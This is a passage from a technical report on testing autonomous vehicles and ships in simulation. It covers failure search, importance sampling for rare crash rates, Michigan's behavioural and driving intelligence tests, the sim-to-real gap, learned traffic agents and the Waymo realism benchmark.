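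Comparing the search with the grid favours the search, however, because the grid maps all the failures while the search stopped after finding one of each kind. Of the 1,331 grid runs, 56 left the road and 52 had no valid plan, so drawing runs at random from the grid would find both kinds after about 37 runs on average. In the larger grid, where 6,174 runs left the road and 720 had no valid plan, random drawing would take about 28 runs, fewer than the 30 with which each search began. The experiment therefore shows that the search needs far fewer runs than a full grid, but not that it needs fewer than random testing. A guided search should help more when failures are much rarer, provided that the danger score increases as scenarios get closer to failure.

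### Testing a ship against the collision regulations

Ships require a more complicated score because they must follow the international regulations for preventing collisions at sea as well as keep their distance. For example, when two power-driven vessels cross, the one with the other on its right must give way, and should do so early and clearly. Human sailors can judge what counts as early and clear, but scoring this by computer requires numerical definitions of both.

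*Automatic simulation-based testing of autonomous ships using Gaussian processes and temporal logic* (2022) describes tests of a collision-avoidance system for a small, fast vessel. The researchers used signal temporal logic, a notation for how quantities may change over time, to write requirements for keeping a safe distance, completing the mission and complying with the regulations. A requirement could be that the vessel turns right by at least 20 degrees within 30 seconds and always stays at least 100 metres from the other vessel.

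Software can then calculate by how much each run meets or breaks a requirement. If the closest distance between the vessels is 140 metres, the run scores 40 for distance. If it is 80 metres, the run scores −20. A negative score means that the vessel broke the requirement.

As in the highway search, a Gaussian process estimates the scores of untested encounters, and the software next simulates those with a low estimate or high uncertainty. It stops when it finds a violation or when the model predicts with enough confidence that the whole range of encounters is safe. For example, if the model estimates a score of 60 for an untested encounter, with a standard deviation of 20, a violation would require a score at least three standard deviations below the estimate, which has a probability of about 0.1 percent.

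This confidence depends on the model's assumption that similar encounters have similar scores. But a collision-avoidance system may turn right when another vessel approaches at one angle and left when the angle differs by a degree. The score can then change abruptly between two tested encounters, and the model may miss a violation there.

### Edge cases from language models

An optimiser can vary only the quantities that somebody has chosen. A language model is trained on text about many kinds of accident, so it might produce situations that the engineers had not considered. Hodge and colleagues tested language models as a source of edge cases, meaning rare situations near the limits of the ODD. The system under test was a simulated robot that had learned to visit numbered tiles around a circular room in order while avoiding obstacles.

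One language model received descriptions of the room, the robot and the safety requirements, and wrote four scenarios at a time. A second model criticised each scenario, and the first revised it. Ordinary software checked the format before the simulator ran the scenario 50 times. If the robot succeeded in 45 runs or fewer, had more than 24 collisions or visited under 75 percent of the tiles on average, the first model wrote variations of the same scenario. Otherwise it had to write one that differed from its recent scenarios. The process ran on a laptop.

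The descriptions helped prevent impossible scenarios. When Hodge and colleagues removed the description of the room, the model made obstacles larger than the rules allowed. Without the description of the robot, it put obstacles on the robot's starting point. They used a second model as the critic because the first tended to approve its own work. The critic still accepted some scenarios with more than the permitted ten obstacles, and they recommend adding a check in ordinary software.

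The robot failed more often and had more collisions in 512 scenarios from language models than in either of two sets of 512 random layouts. In 50 runs of one scenario with a dense cluster of obstacles near the start, it had 89 collisions and ran out of time in 15 runs. The scenarios' written descriptions also help engineers group failures by cause, such as obstacles close to the start.

The models' layouts usually had ten obstacles and 20 tiles, the most allowed, whereas the random sets included many layouts with fewer. A crowded room with more tiles to visit is harder however it is arranged, so the comparison does not show that the models' layouts were particularly clever. A fairer test would use random layouts with the same numbers of obstacles and tiles. The scenario format allowed only stationary obstacles and tiles, so the models could not introduce a new kind of hazard. Hodge and colleagues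 plan to add moving obstacles.

Implausible road scenarios will be harder to filter out. A simple rule can reject a pedestrian who runs at 15 metres per second, but it can't determine whether a pedestrian might plausibly turn back halfway across the road.

### What a search can prove

A failure in simulation proves that the tested version of the software can fail in the simulated scenario. If the safety case claims that the system handles every cut-in within certain ranges, one failure within those ranges refutes the claim for that simulation. Engineers can replay the scenario, find the cause and check a repair. The failure does not show how often such a scenario occurs on real roads, so a two-part test from the University of Michigan combines scenario tests with an estimate of the accident rate.

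A search that finds no failure is much weaker evidence about a system's safety than one that finds a failure. Awasthi and colleagues also tried a greedier rule, which chooses the scenario most likely to exceed the highest danger score so far. When the score was based on sideways distance, five of ten searches found only one of the two kinds of failure within 150 runs. They tended to stay near the first failure they found. The researchers knew that these searches had missed failures only because they had already simulated the full grid, which is usually impractical for developers.

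## Estimating the rate of rare accidents in simulation

A regulator deciding whether to allow a driverless car on the road needs to know how often it will crash. The most direct way to find out is to drive the car and count its accidents, but serious accidents are so rare that this takes a very long time.

### How many miles without a fatality

Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report from the research organisation RAND, calculated the distance needed. Their benchmark was US traffic in 2013, which killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles. If a car causes fatalities at a rate λ per mile, the chance that it drives *n* miles without one is about e<sup>−λ*n*</sup>. To claim with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below λ, a developer has to drive far enough that this chance falls to 5 percent:

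*n* = −ln 0.05 / λ = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10<sup>−8</sup>) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance of about 275 million miles. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles.

Stronger claims need more driving, and claims about more common events need less:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Fatalities | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
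|---|---|---|---|
| Rate is no higher than for human drivers, if none occur | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate is known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate is lower than for human drivers, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

(The last row gives the distance at which the developer would have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.)

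The calculation assumes that the car stays the same, but developers keep changing the software. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a month and gets new software each month. If the developer counts only the miles driven with the current version, a month without a fatality shows that the rate is below 150 per 100 million miles, which is 137 times the human rate. Most updates change little, so the older miles still have some value, but to use them the developer needs separate evidence that the update did not introduce a dangerous fault.

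*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a researcher's mailing-list post from December 2025, objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its mileage. Nobody would build such a car without many precautions, so the post recommends asking how much the driving adds to the confidence engineers already had. Suppose a car's fatality rate is either half the human rate or ten times it. If engineers start out 90 percent sure of the lower rate, they should be 96 percent sure after 10 million miles without a fatality. If they start at 50 percent, they should be only 74 percent sure after the same miles. The result depends heavily on the starting confidence, and the post concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

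### Why plain simulation is also slow

A simulator can drive many more miles than a fleet, but if its traffic is realistic, crashes are just as rare. Suppose the car crashes in one of every million simulated trips, or episodes. The uncertainty in a count of rare events is about the square root of the count, so a 95 percent interval of ±30 percent requires about 43 crashes:

(1.96 / 0.3)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 43

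The developer therefore needs about 43 million episodes. If each takes a minute, 1,000 computers will take a month to run them all, and the developer has to run them again after every significant change to the software.

### Making crashes common and correcting for it

Importance sampling makes it much faster to estimate the rate of rare accidents. The simulator produces dangerous events far more often than they really occur, and engineers correct for this by counting each resulting crash as a fraction of a crash.

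Let *p*(*x*) be the probability of episode *x* in ordinary traffic. The crash probability is the sum of *p*(*x*) over all episodes that end in a crash. Writing 1[crash] for a quantity that is 1 if the episode ends in a crash and 0 otherwise, this is:

*P* = Σ 1[crash] × *p*(*x*)

Now suppose the simulator draws its episodes from a different distribution, *q*(*x*). Multiplying and dividing by *q*(*x*) leaves the sum unchanged:

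*P* = Σ 1[crash] × (*p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)) × *q*(*x*)

The right side is the average of 1[crash] × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*) over episodes drawn from *q*. Engineers can therefore estimate it from *n* simulated episodes:

*P* ≈ (1/*n*) × Σ 1[crash] × *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*)

The ratio *p*/*q* is the weight of the episode. Suppose another driver cuts in dangerously in one episode out of 10,000, the car crashes in 1 percent of those, and it never crashes otherwise. The true crash probability is then one in a million. If the simulator puts a dangerous cut-in into every episode, the car crashes in one episode out of 100, and each crash has a weight of 1/10,000. About 4,200 episodes, instead of 43 million, produce the 42 or so crashes needed for ±30 percent. Multiplying 42 crashes by 1/10,000 and dividing by 4,200 episodes gives the true probability of one in a million.

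The method works only if *q* gives every possible crash some chance of happening. If the car can crash when nobody cuts in, a simulator that always adds a cut-in will miss those crashes. Testers often leave part of the simulation natural as a precaution, but this can make the weights very uneven.

Suppose that only half of the one-in-a-million risk comes from cut-ins, and the other half from drivers who run red lights. The simulator forces a cut-in in half of the episodes and leaves the rest unchanged. A cut-in crash now has a weight of about 0.0002 and a red-light crash a weight of 2, so one red-light crash counts as much as 10,000 cut-in crashes. After 17,000 episodes, the engineers will have seen about 42 cut-in crashes and, with a probability of over 99 percent, no red-light crash. Their estimate will then be about half the true rate, with a misleadingly narrow interval of ±30 percent.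 Estimating the total rate to that precision would still take about 43 million episodes, as many as without forced cut-ins.

Weights also become uneven when the simulator changes many moves in one episode, because an episode's weight is the product of the weights of all its moves. If each changed move multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, 20 such moves increase the number of episodes needed by a factor of about 87, and 100 increase it by a factor of about five billion. A good test therefore changes only the few moves that affect whether an accident happens.

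### Traffic built from recordings

To calculate the weights, engineers need to know how likely each move is in ordinary traffic. They get these probabilities from a naturalistic driving environment, a simulation in which road users make each move as often as they do in recorded traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) built one for highways in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, using recordings from cars that volunteers had driven in Michigan.

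The researchers selected recordings of highway-speed driving on dry roads in daylight, which contained about 14,000 lane changes. They sorted them by situation, such as following another car or changing lanes beside one, and by the vehicles' speeds and the gaps between them. For each situation, they counted how often drivers chose each of 33 actions: a lane change to the left or right, or one of 31 rates of acceleration. In the simulation, every vehicle chooses an action at random once a second, with probabilities that match these frequencies.

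Researchers can record city traffic from the roadside. *Nature Publication on simulated vehicles that reduce cost and time*, a news item from CCAT, a transport research centre at the University of Michigan, describes intersections in Ann Arbor and Detroit with sensors that capture the speed and direction of cars and pedestrians.

Feng and colleagues checked their highway model by simulating about 20,000 kilometres of traffic. The speeds and the gaps between vehicles closely matched those in the recordings. But a model can match ordinary traffic and still leave out dangerous behaviour. This one limits braking to 4 metres per second squared, so no simulated driver can make a real emergency stop.

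### Choosing which driver misbehaves, and when

The researchers then made the traffic more dangerous at selected moments. At every step, for each action a nearby vehicle could take, the software multiplies the action's natural probability by the estimated chance that it would lead to a crash with the tested car. It adds up the results for each vehicle and changes the probabilities of the next action only for the vehicle with the highest total. All other vehicles still behave naturally.

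Suppose the selected vehicle has three possible actions. The software draws from the natural probabilities half the time. In the other half, it draws in proportion to the products, which here makes hard braking 25 percent likely and a cut-in 75 percent likely:

| Action | Natural probability | Estimated chance of a crash | Probability in the test | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 0.989 | 0 | 0.49 | 2 |
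| Brake hard | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Cut in | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.003 |

The tester does not know how the tested car will react and so estimates the chance of a crash using a standard driving model in place of the car. If that model is poor, the test needs more episodes, but the estimated crash rate is still right on average because the weights depend only on the two sets of probabilities, both of which are available to the software.

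In the highway experiments, where each test covered 400 metres, the software changed fewer than 2 percent of the moves near the tested car. The number of tests needed for a 90 percent interval of ±30 percent fell from 44 million to 87,000 for one simulated car and from 141 million to 23,000 for another.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the fixed fifty-fifty mixture with a neural network that sets the probability of the dangerous action at each critical moment. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and adjusts itself according to a reward. The reward was highest when the weights of the crashes kept the uncertainty of the final estimate small.

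Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this kind of task because almost nothing in the training data concerns a crash. The researchers therefore deleted every moment when no crash was close and joined the rest together, a method they call dense reinforcement learning. Mcity, the university's test facility, gives another driver running a red light as an example of a moment that remains. In a simpler experiment that aimed only to cause as many crashes as possible, they deleted 99.3 percent of the time steps. A network trained on the remaining steps learned to cause crashes, while one trained on all the data did not.

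On a simulated two-lane highway, the trained traffic reduced the number of tests needed from 190 million in plain simulation to 91,000, about 2,100 times fewer. The car crashed once in about 310 tests instead of once in 6.3 million, or 20,000 times as often. If all crashes had had equal weights, about 9,400 tests would have been enough, so the uneven weights made the test about ten times longer.

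The researchers also tested a real car on two tracks, surrounded by simulated vehicles that its software treated as real. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on the highway track and 117 on the urban one. In natural traffic, each estimate would have taken more than 20 million tests.

One way of training the network led to an estimated crash rate that was too low. The researchers discovered this by comparing the estimate with results from 234 million tests in natural simulated traffic. A developer who uses the method to avoid running that many tests would not have this check.

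### The Behavioral Competency Test

*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, a two-part study that Henry Liu and colleagues at Michigan published in October 2026, turns these methods into a test that an outside body could run without knowing how the car's software works. The first half, the Behavioral Competency Test, resembles a driving test for people and examines 14 skills, such as responding to a vehicle that cuts in or merging into a roundabout.

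The researchers prepared the cut-in test as follows:

1. They described each cut-in by two numbers, the gap and the difference in speed when the other vehicle starts to move across.
2. They extracted 11,701 cut-ins from recorded traffic to find which combinations occur.
3. For each combination, they calculated the gentlest braking that would avoid a collision and compared it with how hard human drivers brake. Cases that need between 4.4 and 7.1 metres per second squared count as high-risk.
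4. They discarded trivial and impossible cases and chose 36 of the others, with more from the high-risk range.

The 14 skills had 783 cases in total, and each case ran three times. A car fails a skill if it collides in even one run. The researchers chose the cases to give 95 percent confidence that a car that passes all the cases for a skill has that skill. This assumes that a car that passes one case will also pass similar ones. In the cut-in test, the researchers assumed zero chance of a hidden failure near a passed case, so the 95 percent is not a measured failure rate.

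Part II of the study applies the test to Autoware.Universe, a free and widely used driving system, in a simulation of Mcity's streets. The software received the true positions of all objects, so the results concern its decisions and not its perception. It passed six skills: responding to a cut-in, following a vehicle, responding to a vehicle that drifts over from the next lane, stopping for a pedestrian at a crosswalk, stopping behind a badly parked vehicle and obeying a traffic light. It failed the other eight:

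| Skill | Cases | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Respond to a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk | 33 | 79% |
| Respond to an oncoming vehicle that drifts into the lane | 51 | 71% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning left across its path | 99 | 56% |
| Respond to a vehicle entering a roundabout | 74 | 46% |
| Turn right | 37 | 32% |
| Enter a roundabout | 40 | 7% |
| Respond to a vehicle turning right | 72 | 3% |
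| Turn left across oncoming traffic | 91 | 3% |

The cases are much harder than ordinary driving, so these percentages are not accident rates. The hardest oncoming-vehicle cases leave only 0.5 to 1.3 seconds for a lane change, and few people could change lanes that quickly. But the software also collided in easier cases, and it did not steer aside in any of the 153 runs with an oncoming vehicle.

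A car can pass a test without driving well. In about half the runs in which a vehicle drifted over from the next lane, the car left so little room that the researchers classed its driving as aggressive. In 31 of the 108 runs, the car's front moved past the other vehicle's rear, so the two were side by side. But when the car followed another vehicle at a steady speed, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, more than twice the gap human drivers normally leave.

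### The Driving Intelligence Test

The second half of the Michigan framework, the Driving Intelligence Test, estimates the car's crash rate. The car drives laps of a route with junctions, roundabouts and a main road, among traffic that behaves naturally except for an occasional dangerous move. Each lap ends when the car completes it or crashes.

Recorded driving contains too few crashes to show how often each type occurs, so Liu and colleagues added human error to their simulated drivers. At every step, each driver has a small chance of overlooking one of the six nearest vehicles for a while, which can lead to a dangerous cut-in or a collision in a roundabout. The researchers adjusted the probabilities of these errors and reran the simulation until the frequency of each type of crash was close to real statistics. In the final version, simulated human drivers crashed 2.93 times per million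 miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash records.

Autoware.Universe drove about 3,500 laps, which took around 936 hours on cloud computers. Its estimated crash rate was 3.01 per thousand miles, or about one crash every 330 miles, compared with one every 330,000 miles for human drivers. The comparison is not quite fair, because the simulation also counts gentle bumps that a driver might never report. Kalra and Paddock suggest that the true number of US crashes may be about twice the reported number, but correcting for this would still leave the software's crash rate hundreds of times higher than that of human drivers. The researchers note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems such as Waymo's.

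The laps also revealed faults that nobody had been looking for. In one small roundabout, the software replanned its path when another vehicle edged in, then stopped permanently. This happened only when the two vehicles were in particular relative positions, which a scripted test could easily have missed. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. The simulation also exposed the two right-of-way problems described earlier, one at a green light and one in roundabouts.

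The experiment is weaker evidence that the method can measure the crash rate of a safe car. The car in the experiment crashed once every 330 miles, so plain simulation would produce 43 crashes in about 14,000 miles, and importance sampling was hardly necessary. For a car as safe as a human driver, the same precision would take about 14 million miles of plain simulation. The best evidence that the method works at such low crash rates comes from Feng and colleagues' 2021 highway experiments, in which one of the simulated cars crashed about as rarely as human drivers do.

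Liu and colleagues also tried both halves of the framework on a real test track. A Tesla running Full Self-Driving faced a dummy vehicle turning left and a dummy child crossing the road, in five cases each, and avoided all ten collisions. By the same reasoning as for mileage, even a car that fails a quarter of such cases would have about a 6 percent chance of passing ten chosen at random. A Lincoln running Autoware.Universe drove laps among simulated vehicles and crashed in various ways, as in the simulation. In one crash, it had a green light and slowed for a vehicle running a red light, but still hit it.

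### When the traffic model is wrong

All these estimates depend on the natural probabilities, *p*. Suppose dangerous cut-ins happen once in 10,000 episodes on the road, but the traffic model assumes once in 20,000. Every cut-in crash then receives half the weight it should, and the estimated rate of such crashes is half the true one. More runs narrow the interval around this estimate but do not correct it. Feng and colleagues call their method unbiased because it gives the same average result as the natural simulation, which may still differ from real traffic.

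Such an error can also make the more dangerous of two software versions look safer. In this example, version A handles cut-ins better and version B handles junctions better:

| Crashes per 10 million miles | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| After cut-ins | 4 | 8 |
| At junctions | 7 | 4 |
| **True total** | 11 | 12 |
| **Estimate if the model halves cut-ins** | 9 | 8 |

Researchers check for errors like this by comparing the model with real traffic. In 2021, Feng and colleagues compared speeds and gaps, which tests whether ordinary driving is realistic but gives little evidence about rare mistakes. Liu and colleagues compared crashes, including their types and the kinds of road where they happened. This is more relevant to rare mistakes, but they had tuned the model to real crash statistics, so the close match is partly a result of the tuning and is not independent confirmation. They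 had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

A model can also match real crash statistics because its errors cancel out. The number of cut-in crashes among human drivers depends on how often people cut in and how often the driver behind fails to avoid a crash. If the model halves the first rate and doubles the second, its crash rate for human drivers will still be correct. When the tested car replaces the driver behind, only the first error remains, so the car's estimated rate of cut-in crashes is half what it should be. To detect this, researchers would have to compare how often dangerous cut-ins occur in the simulation and in recordings, including the many that don't end in a crash.

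Developers can at least check how much their result depends on a doubtful probability without repeating the simulation, because *p* enters the estimate only through the weights. If they have stored every crash and the moves that led to it, they can double the assumed frequency of dangerous cut-ins and recalculate the weights and the crash rate in seconds. If the car would then miss its safety target, they need better data on how often people cut in, because simulating more miles will not reduce that uncertainty.

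## How far simulation results can be trusted

Simulating more miles cannot correct a wrong traffic model. Besides traffic, a simulator has to model the car's brakes and tyres, the data from its sensors and the speed of its computer. Engineers use the term "reality gap" for the difference between how a system behaves in simulation and in the world.

Differences between the simulator and the real world can mislead developers in two ways. If the simulator is easier than the real world, the car passes tests that it would fail on a road, which creates false confidence. If it is harder, engineers spend time on failures that would not happen on a road. False confidence is more dangerous because nobody looks for the failures that the simulator missed.

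*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies that measure the reality gap or try to reduce it. It divides a test into six components: the road and weather, the other road users, sensing, the car's estimate of its position, its physical response to commands, and the computer that runs the driving software. Each can be real or simulated. In the Michigan track tests, for example, a real car drove among simulated vehicles.

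### Where simulation and reality differ

A simulator uses equations to calculate how a car responds to steering and braking. Suppose the equations use a braking deceleration of 6 metres per second squared, but the real car manages only 5.5 on the same road. From 20 metres per second, the real car needs 36.4 metres to stop instead of 33.3. If the simulated car stops 2 metres short of a pedestrian, the real car would hit them. Engineers can find this kind of error by measuring the car's braking on a track.

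Sensor data are hard to simulate accurately. A lidar model has to account for how strongly each surface reflects the laser and how many points disappear in rain or spray. Looking at the simulated data is a poor check, because real and synthetic inputs can look alike and still produce different responses inside a neural network, as Lambertenghi and colleagues note.

Timing errors arise when the driving software runs on a different computer from the one in the car. If the test computer finishes each plan 0.1 seconds sooner, a car at 20 metres per second starts braking 2 metres earlier in simulation than on the road. Only two of the reviewed studies try to reproduce the timing of the car's computer.

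The behaviour of other road users is the remaining source, and no measurement on a track can settle it. The review counts 109 studies that aim to make scenarios and road users more realistic, 105 that concern perception, 37 that concern vehicle dynamics and 7 that concern the car's estimate of its own position. (Some studies appear in more than one group.)

Few of these studies trace how a simulation error affects safety. A discrepancy matters for safety if it changes how the car drives and so turns a pass into a failure, or the reverse. A small delay can do this if the car would otherwise only just have stopped in time, whereas a more realistic image may not change the result. Lambertenghi and colleagues sorted the studies' measurements into sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Only 61 of the 235 studies measured at least two of these, and only three measured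 all four. Even those three may not show that one discrepancy caused another. The review recommends running the same scenarios in simulation and in reality, and reporting how often the two disagree in each direction.

### Recorded traffic that cannot react

Rahmani and colleagues report that popular simulators usually control other vehicles with simple rules or replay their recorded movements. A replay is accurate as long as the tested car drives exactly as the recorded car did, but even small differences accumulate. If the tested car drives 1 metre per second slower, after eight seconds it is 8 metres behind the recorded car's position, and a replayed vehicle that was following 8 metres behind the recorded car will have driven into it.

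Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *ReactSim-Bench*, measured how badly replays can fail. They used planning software to give the car in recorded scenes a different path, such as a lane change or a turn in another direction. They kept 2,636 scenes in which the new path created a conflict that other drivers could reasonably have avoided. When they replayed the recorded traffic around the new path, the car collided with another road user in 83 percent of the scenes, and the time to collision fell below half a second in 98 percent.

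These percentages show that replays are least reliable when the tested car gets in somebody's way, which is mostly what safety tests examine. They don't measure how often ordinary replays mislead, because the researchers chose scenes with conflicts.

### How simulated road users learn to drive

The alternative is to fill the simulator with road users that react. Many are controlled by neural networks trained by imitation learning. At each moment of a recording, the network predicts what a road user will do next, and training adjusts the network so that its prediction is closer to what the person did. Several leading models choose each movement from a fixed list of short movements, much as a language model chooses its next word.

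During this training, every prediction starts from a recorded situation, but in simulation each one starts from the result of the network's own earlier choices, so errors accumulate. If a simulated driver drifts 10 centimetres to the side in every half-second step, the vehicle is 1.6 metres off course after eight seconds. It may then be in a situation that never appeared in the recordings and that the network has not learned to handle.

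Developers therefore train the network further while it drives in simulation. In a method called CAT-K, the network generates several likely movements at each step, and the software selects the one closest to the recording. The network thus trains on positions it has reached itself, which stay close to the recorded ones.

*RLFTSim* (Ahmadi, Schofield and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning instead. It simulates each scene several times, calculates a realism score for the whole group of runs, and then recalculates the score with each run left out in turn. For example, if the score is 0.76 without run A, 0.78 without run B, 0.79 without run C, and 0.79 without run D, the average of these four scores is 0.78. Run A's reward is 0.78 − 0.76 = 0.02, because the group is less realistic without it, while runs C and D each receive −0.01. The network becomes more likely to repeat the kind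 of driving in run A.

### The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge

The realism score that Ahmadi and colleagues use comes from the best-known benchmark for simulated road users. Under the rules in Waymo's *Sim Agents*, researchers receive one second of recorded traffic and a map, and must simulate 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Only one outcome was recorded, so the benchmark measures how probable that outcome is given the simulated versions.

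If a cyclist in the recording rides at 4.5 metres per second, and the simulated cyclist's speed is between 4 and 5 metres per second a quarter of the time, the recorded speed gets a likelihood of 0.25. The benchmark makes similar calculations for acceleration, distance to other road users, collisions, leaving the road and other features, then takes a weighted average, with higher scores being better.

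Cornelisse calculated reference values for the scale in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, using recordings without collisions or departures from the road. The rule-based simulator in the table is SUMO, and its score comes from *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025). Ahmadi and colleagues list the other results.

| What controls the road users | Score | Scenes and scoring |
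|---|---|---|
| Copies of the recorded movements | 0.820 | Cleaned recordings |
| RLFTSim | 0.7867 | 2025 benchmark |
| TrajTok | 0.7861 | 2025 benchmark |
| SMART, further trained with CAT-K | 0.7856 | 2025 benchmark |
| SMART, imitation learning only | 0.7824 | 2025 benchmark |
| SUMO | 0.653 | 2024 benchmark |
| Random movements | 0.454 | Cleaned recordings |

Scores from different sets of scenes are only roughly comparable, but by this measure learned road users are clearly more realistic than SUMO's. The order at the top means little because the leading two models are 0.0006 apart and the standard error of a single score is about 0.0003. Ahmadi and colleagues warn that scores may have levelled off partly because the measure is inadequate. According to its *Challenges* page, Waymo is not holding a formal competition in 2026 but is keeping the leaderboards open.

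Testers also need to control what simulated road users do, for example to make a driver turn across the tested car's path. This control can make the simulation less realistic. *Controllable Sim Agents with Behavior Latents* (2026) reports a score of 0.7145 for a model with adjustable behaviour. But the loss can be small. When Ahmadi and colleagues trained their model to send road users to chosen destinations, its score on a validation set fell only from 0.7830 to 0.7819. The share of road users that failed to pass within 2 metres of their destination fell from 16.6 to 9.2 percent.

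### Realistic on average, wrong before a crash

A high average score is weak evidence that a model is accurate in the seconds before a crash, because the recordings consist almost entirely of ordinary driving. If a model that averages 0.787 began scoring zero in one scene out of a thousand, its average would fall by less than 0.001, which could lower its leaderboard rank by a place or two. If that scene is the only one in which somebody nearly crashes, the model is wrong in the scene that a safety test depends on.

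Ordinary driving also may not reveal how drivers react in an emergency. If the tested car pulls out 30 metres in front of another car travelling at 15 metres per second, a simulated driver who reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared stops after about 26 metres. A real driver who is looking at a phone, reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard hits the tested car at almost 12 metres per second. In steady traffic, the two drivers might keep the same speeds and distances, so comparing their averages would not distinguish them.

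Cornelisse found that, in 5,000 randomly chosen scenes, 4.2 percent of the recorded trajectories appeared to contain a collision and 16.3 percent a departure from the road. Since the recordings show normal driving, nearly all the collisions must be labelling errors. Collisions and departures from the road make up half the benchmark's score, so a model gains by reproducing these errors. When Cornelisse tested an imaginary driver that copied the recorded movements perfectly but never collided or left the road, it scored only 0.72, which would have placed it 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard at the time.

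The score also does not measure timing. If a recorded driver brakes hard just before reaching a junction, a simulated driver who brakes equally hard three seconds later, when already in the junction, can get the same score for acceleration.

Other comparisons confirm that a driving model can be more realistic without being safer. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares a model trained on 52 days of human driving with simulated drivers that learned mostly by driving among copies of themselves. The model trained on human driving scored higher on realism, 0.755 against 0.725, but collided more often.

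Zhang and colleagues tested how learned road users react when the car follows an unexpected path. The table gives the number of road users per 100 scenes that were at fault in a collision with the car:

| Model | Model controls the car too | Car follows an unexpected path |
|---|---|---|
| SMART | 1.3 | 14.2 |
| SMART with CAT-K | 1.0 | 14.3 |
| TrajTok | 1.0 | 14.1 |
| Replay of the recording | Not tested | 98.3 |

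All three models are far better than a replay, but they collide 11 to 15 times as often when something else controls the car. A model that controls every agent can coordinate their movements, but in a real test it must respond to a car it does not control. Some of the increase also arises because the unexpected paths were chosen to cause conflicts.

A simulation raises false alarms about the tested car when the other simulated drivers fail to brake where real drivers would, and it hides the car's mistakes when they always brake in time.

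### Simulators that generate sensor data

Conventional simulators render camera images from hand-built 3D models. Newer ones can reconstruct a recorded street or generate images with a neural network. A learned world model generates what happens next from the scene so far and the car's latest action. Some world models generate only road users' movements, while others also generate the sensor data.

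Waymo announced a world model of the second kind in 2026. Lambertenghi and colleagues write that engineers can control what it generates and that it produces data for several sensors. Such a simulator can test perception and driving together, let the car leave its recorded path, and show situations that no car has recorded.

The world model also has to generate whatever the recordings do not contain. If the tested car moves 2 metres to the left, its cameras may capture part of the street that a parked van hid in the recording. The model must then fill in that part, including whether a child is standing there. Lambertenghi and colleagues therefore recommend checking views from new positions, the reactions of road users, consistency over time, and agreement between sensors. For example, a cyclist should not change shape from one frame to the next, or appear in the camera data but not in the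 lidar data.

Simulated tests can miss faults in the driving software if the simulator learned from similar recordings. Suppose those recordings contain hardly any people in wheelchairs at night. The driving software may then fail to recognise them, and the simulator may rarely generate them or may make them look like ordinary pedestrians. The car could pass millions of simulated tests without the fault being revealed.

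Lambertenghi and colleagues advise keeping evaluation data separate from the data used to train the simulator and the driving software. This prevents a model from scoring well by memorising the test. The separate data sets will still share the same gaps if they all come from the same cities and seasons, so developers also need evidence from other sources, such as crash reports and tests with physical objects.

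### Repeating simulated tests on a track

The most direct check on a simulator is to run the same scenario in simulation and in the real world. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did this at a test site in California. They built a detailed virtual copy of the site's streets from laser scans and photographs, and connected it to Apollo, the driving software that their real test car used.

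In their scenario, the car turned right at a junction while a pedestrian crossed, hesitated and walked on. The researchers varied when the pedestrian started, how far they walked before hesitating, and how long they hesitated. A run counted as unsafe if the centres of the car and the pedestrian came within 2.5 metres of each other. About 2 percent of 1,294 simulated cases were unsafe. The researchers chose seven cases and repeated them on the track with a dummy:

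| Result in simulation | Cases | Runs on the track | Unsafe runs on the track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Safe, but close to unsafe cases | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clearly safe | 2 | 5 | 0 |

The track therefore reproduced 62.5 percent of the simulated failures and 93.3 percent of the simulated passes. With so few runs, both figures are highly uncertain. Even if every run were independent, the 95 percent intervals would be about 24 to 91 percent for the failures and 68 to almost 100 percent for the passes.

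The simulator was useful for finding failures, since one of the eight runs ended in a real collision with the dummy. Its passes are less reassuring than they look because there are so many of them. About 26 of the 1,294 cases failed in simulation, and at the rate seen on the track, about 16 of those would be unsafe in reality. If just 1.3 percent of the 1,268 simulated passes were also unsafe in reality, the simulator would have missed as many dangerous cases as it found, and fifteen runs are far too few to rule that out.

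Individual results varied widely. In one case that was safe in simulation, the smallest distance was 5.85 metres in the simulation but 1.94 metres in one run on the track. Some of this variation came from the track equipment. A person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out, so it did not always move at the intended moment.

To remove this effect, Fremont and colleagues measured how the dummy had moved in four of the runs and simulated those movements five times each. The simulated car still turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator did not model a slight slope correctly. The five simulations also differed from one another. The simulator always gives the same output for the same input, so the variation must have come from Apollo or from the timing of its connection to the simulator.

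The track runs also helped explain the failures. In the collision, the software failed to detect the dummy for at least a second. In four of the other five unsafe runs, it switched back and forth between giving way and going first, and in the fifth it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car.

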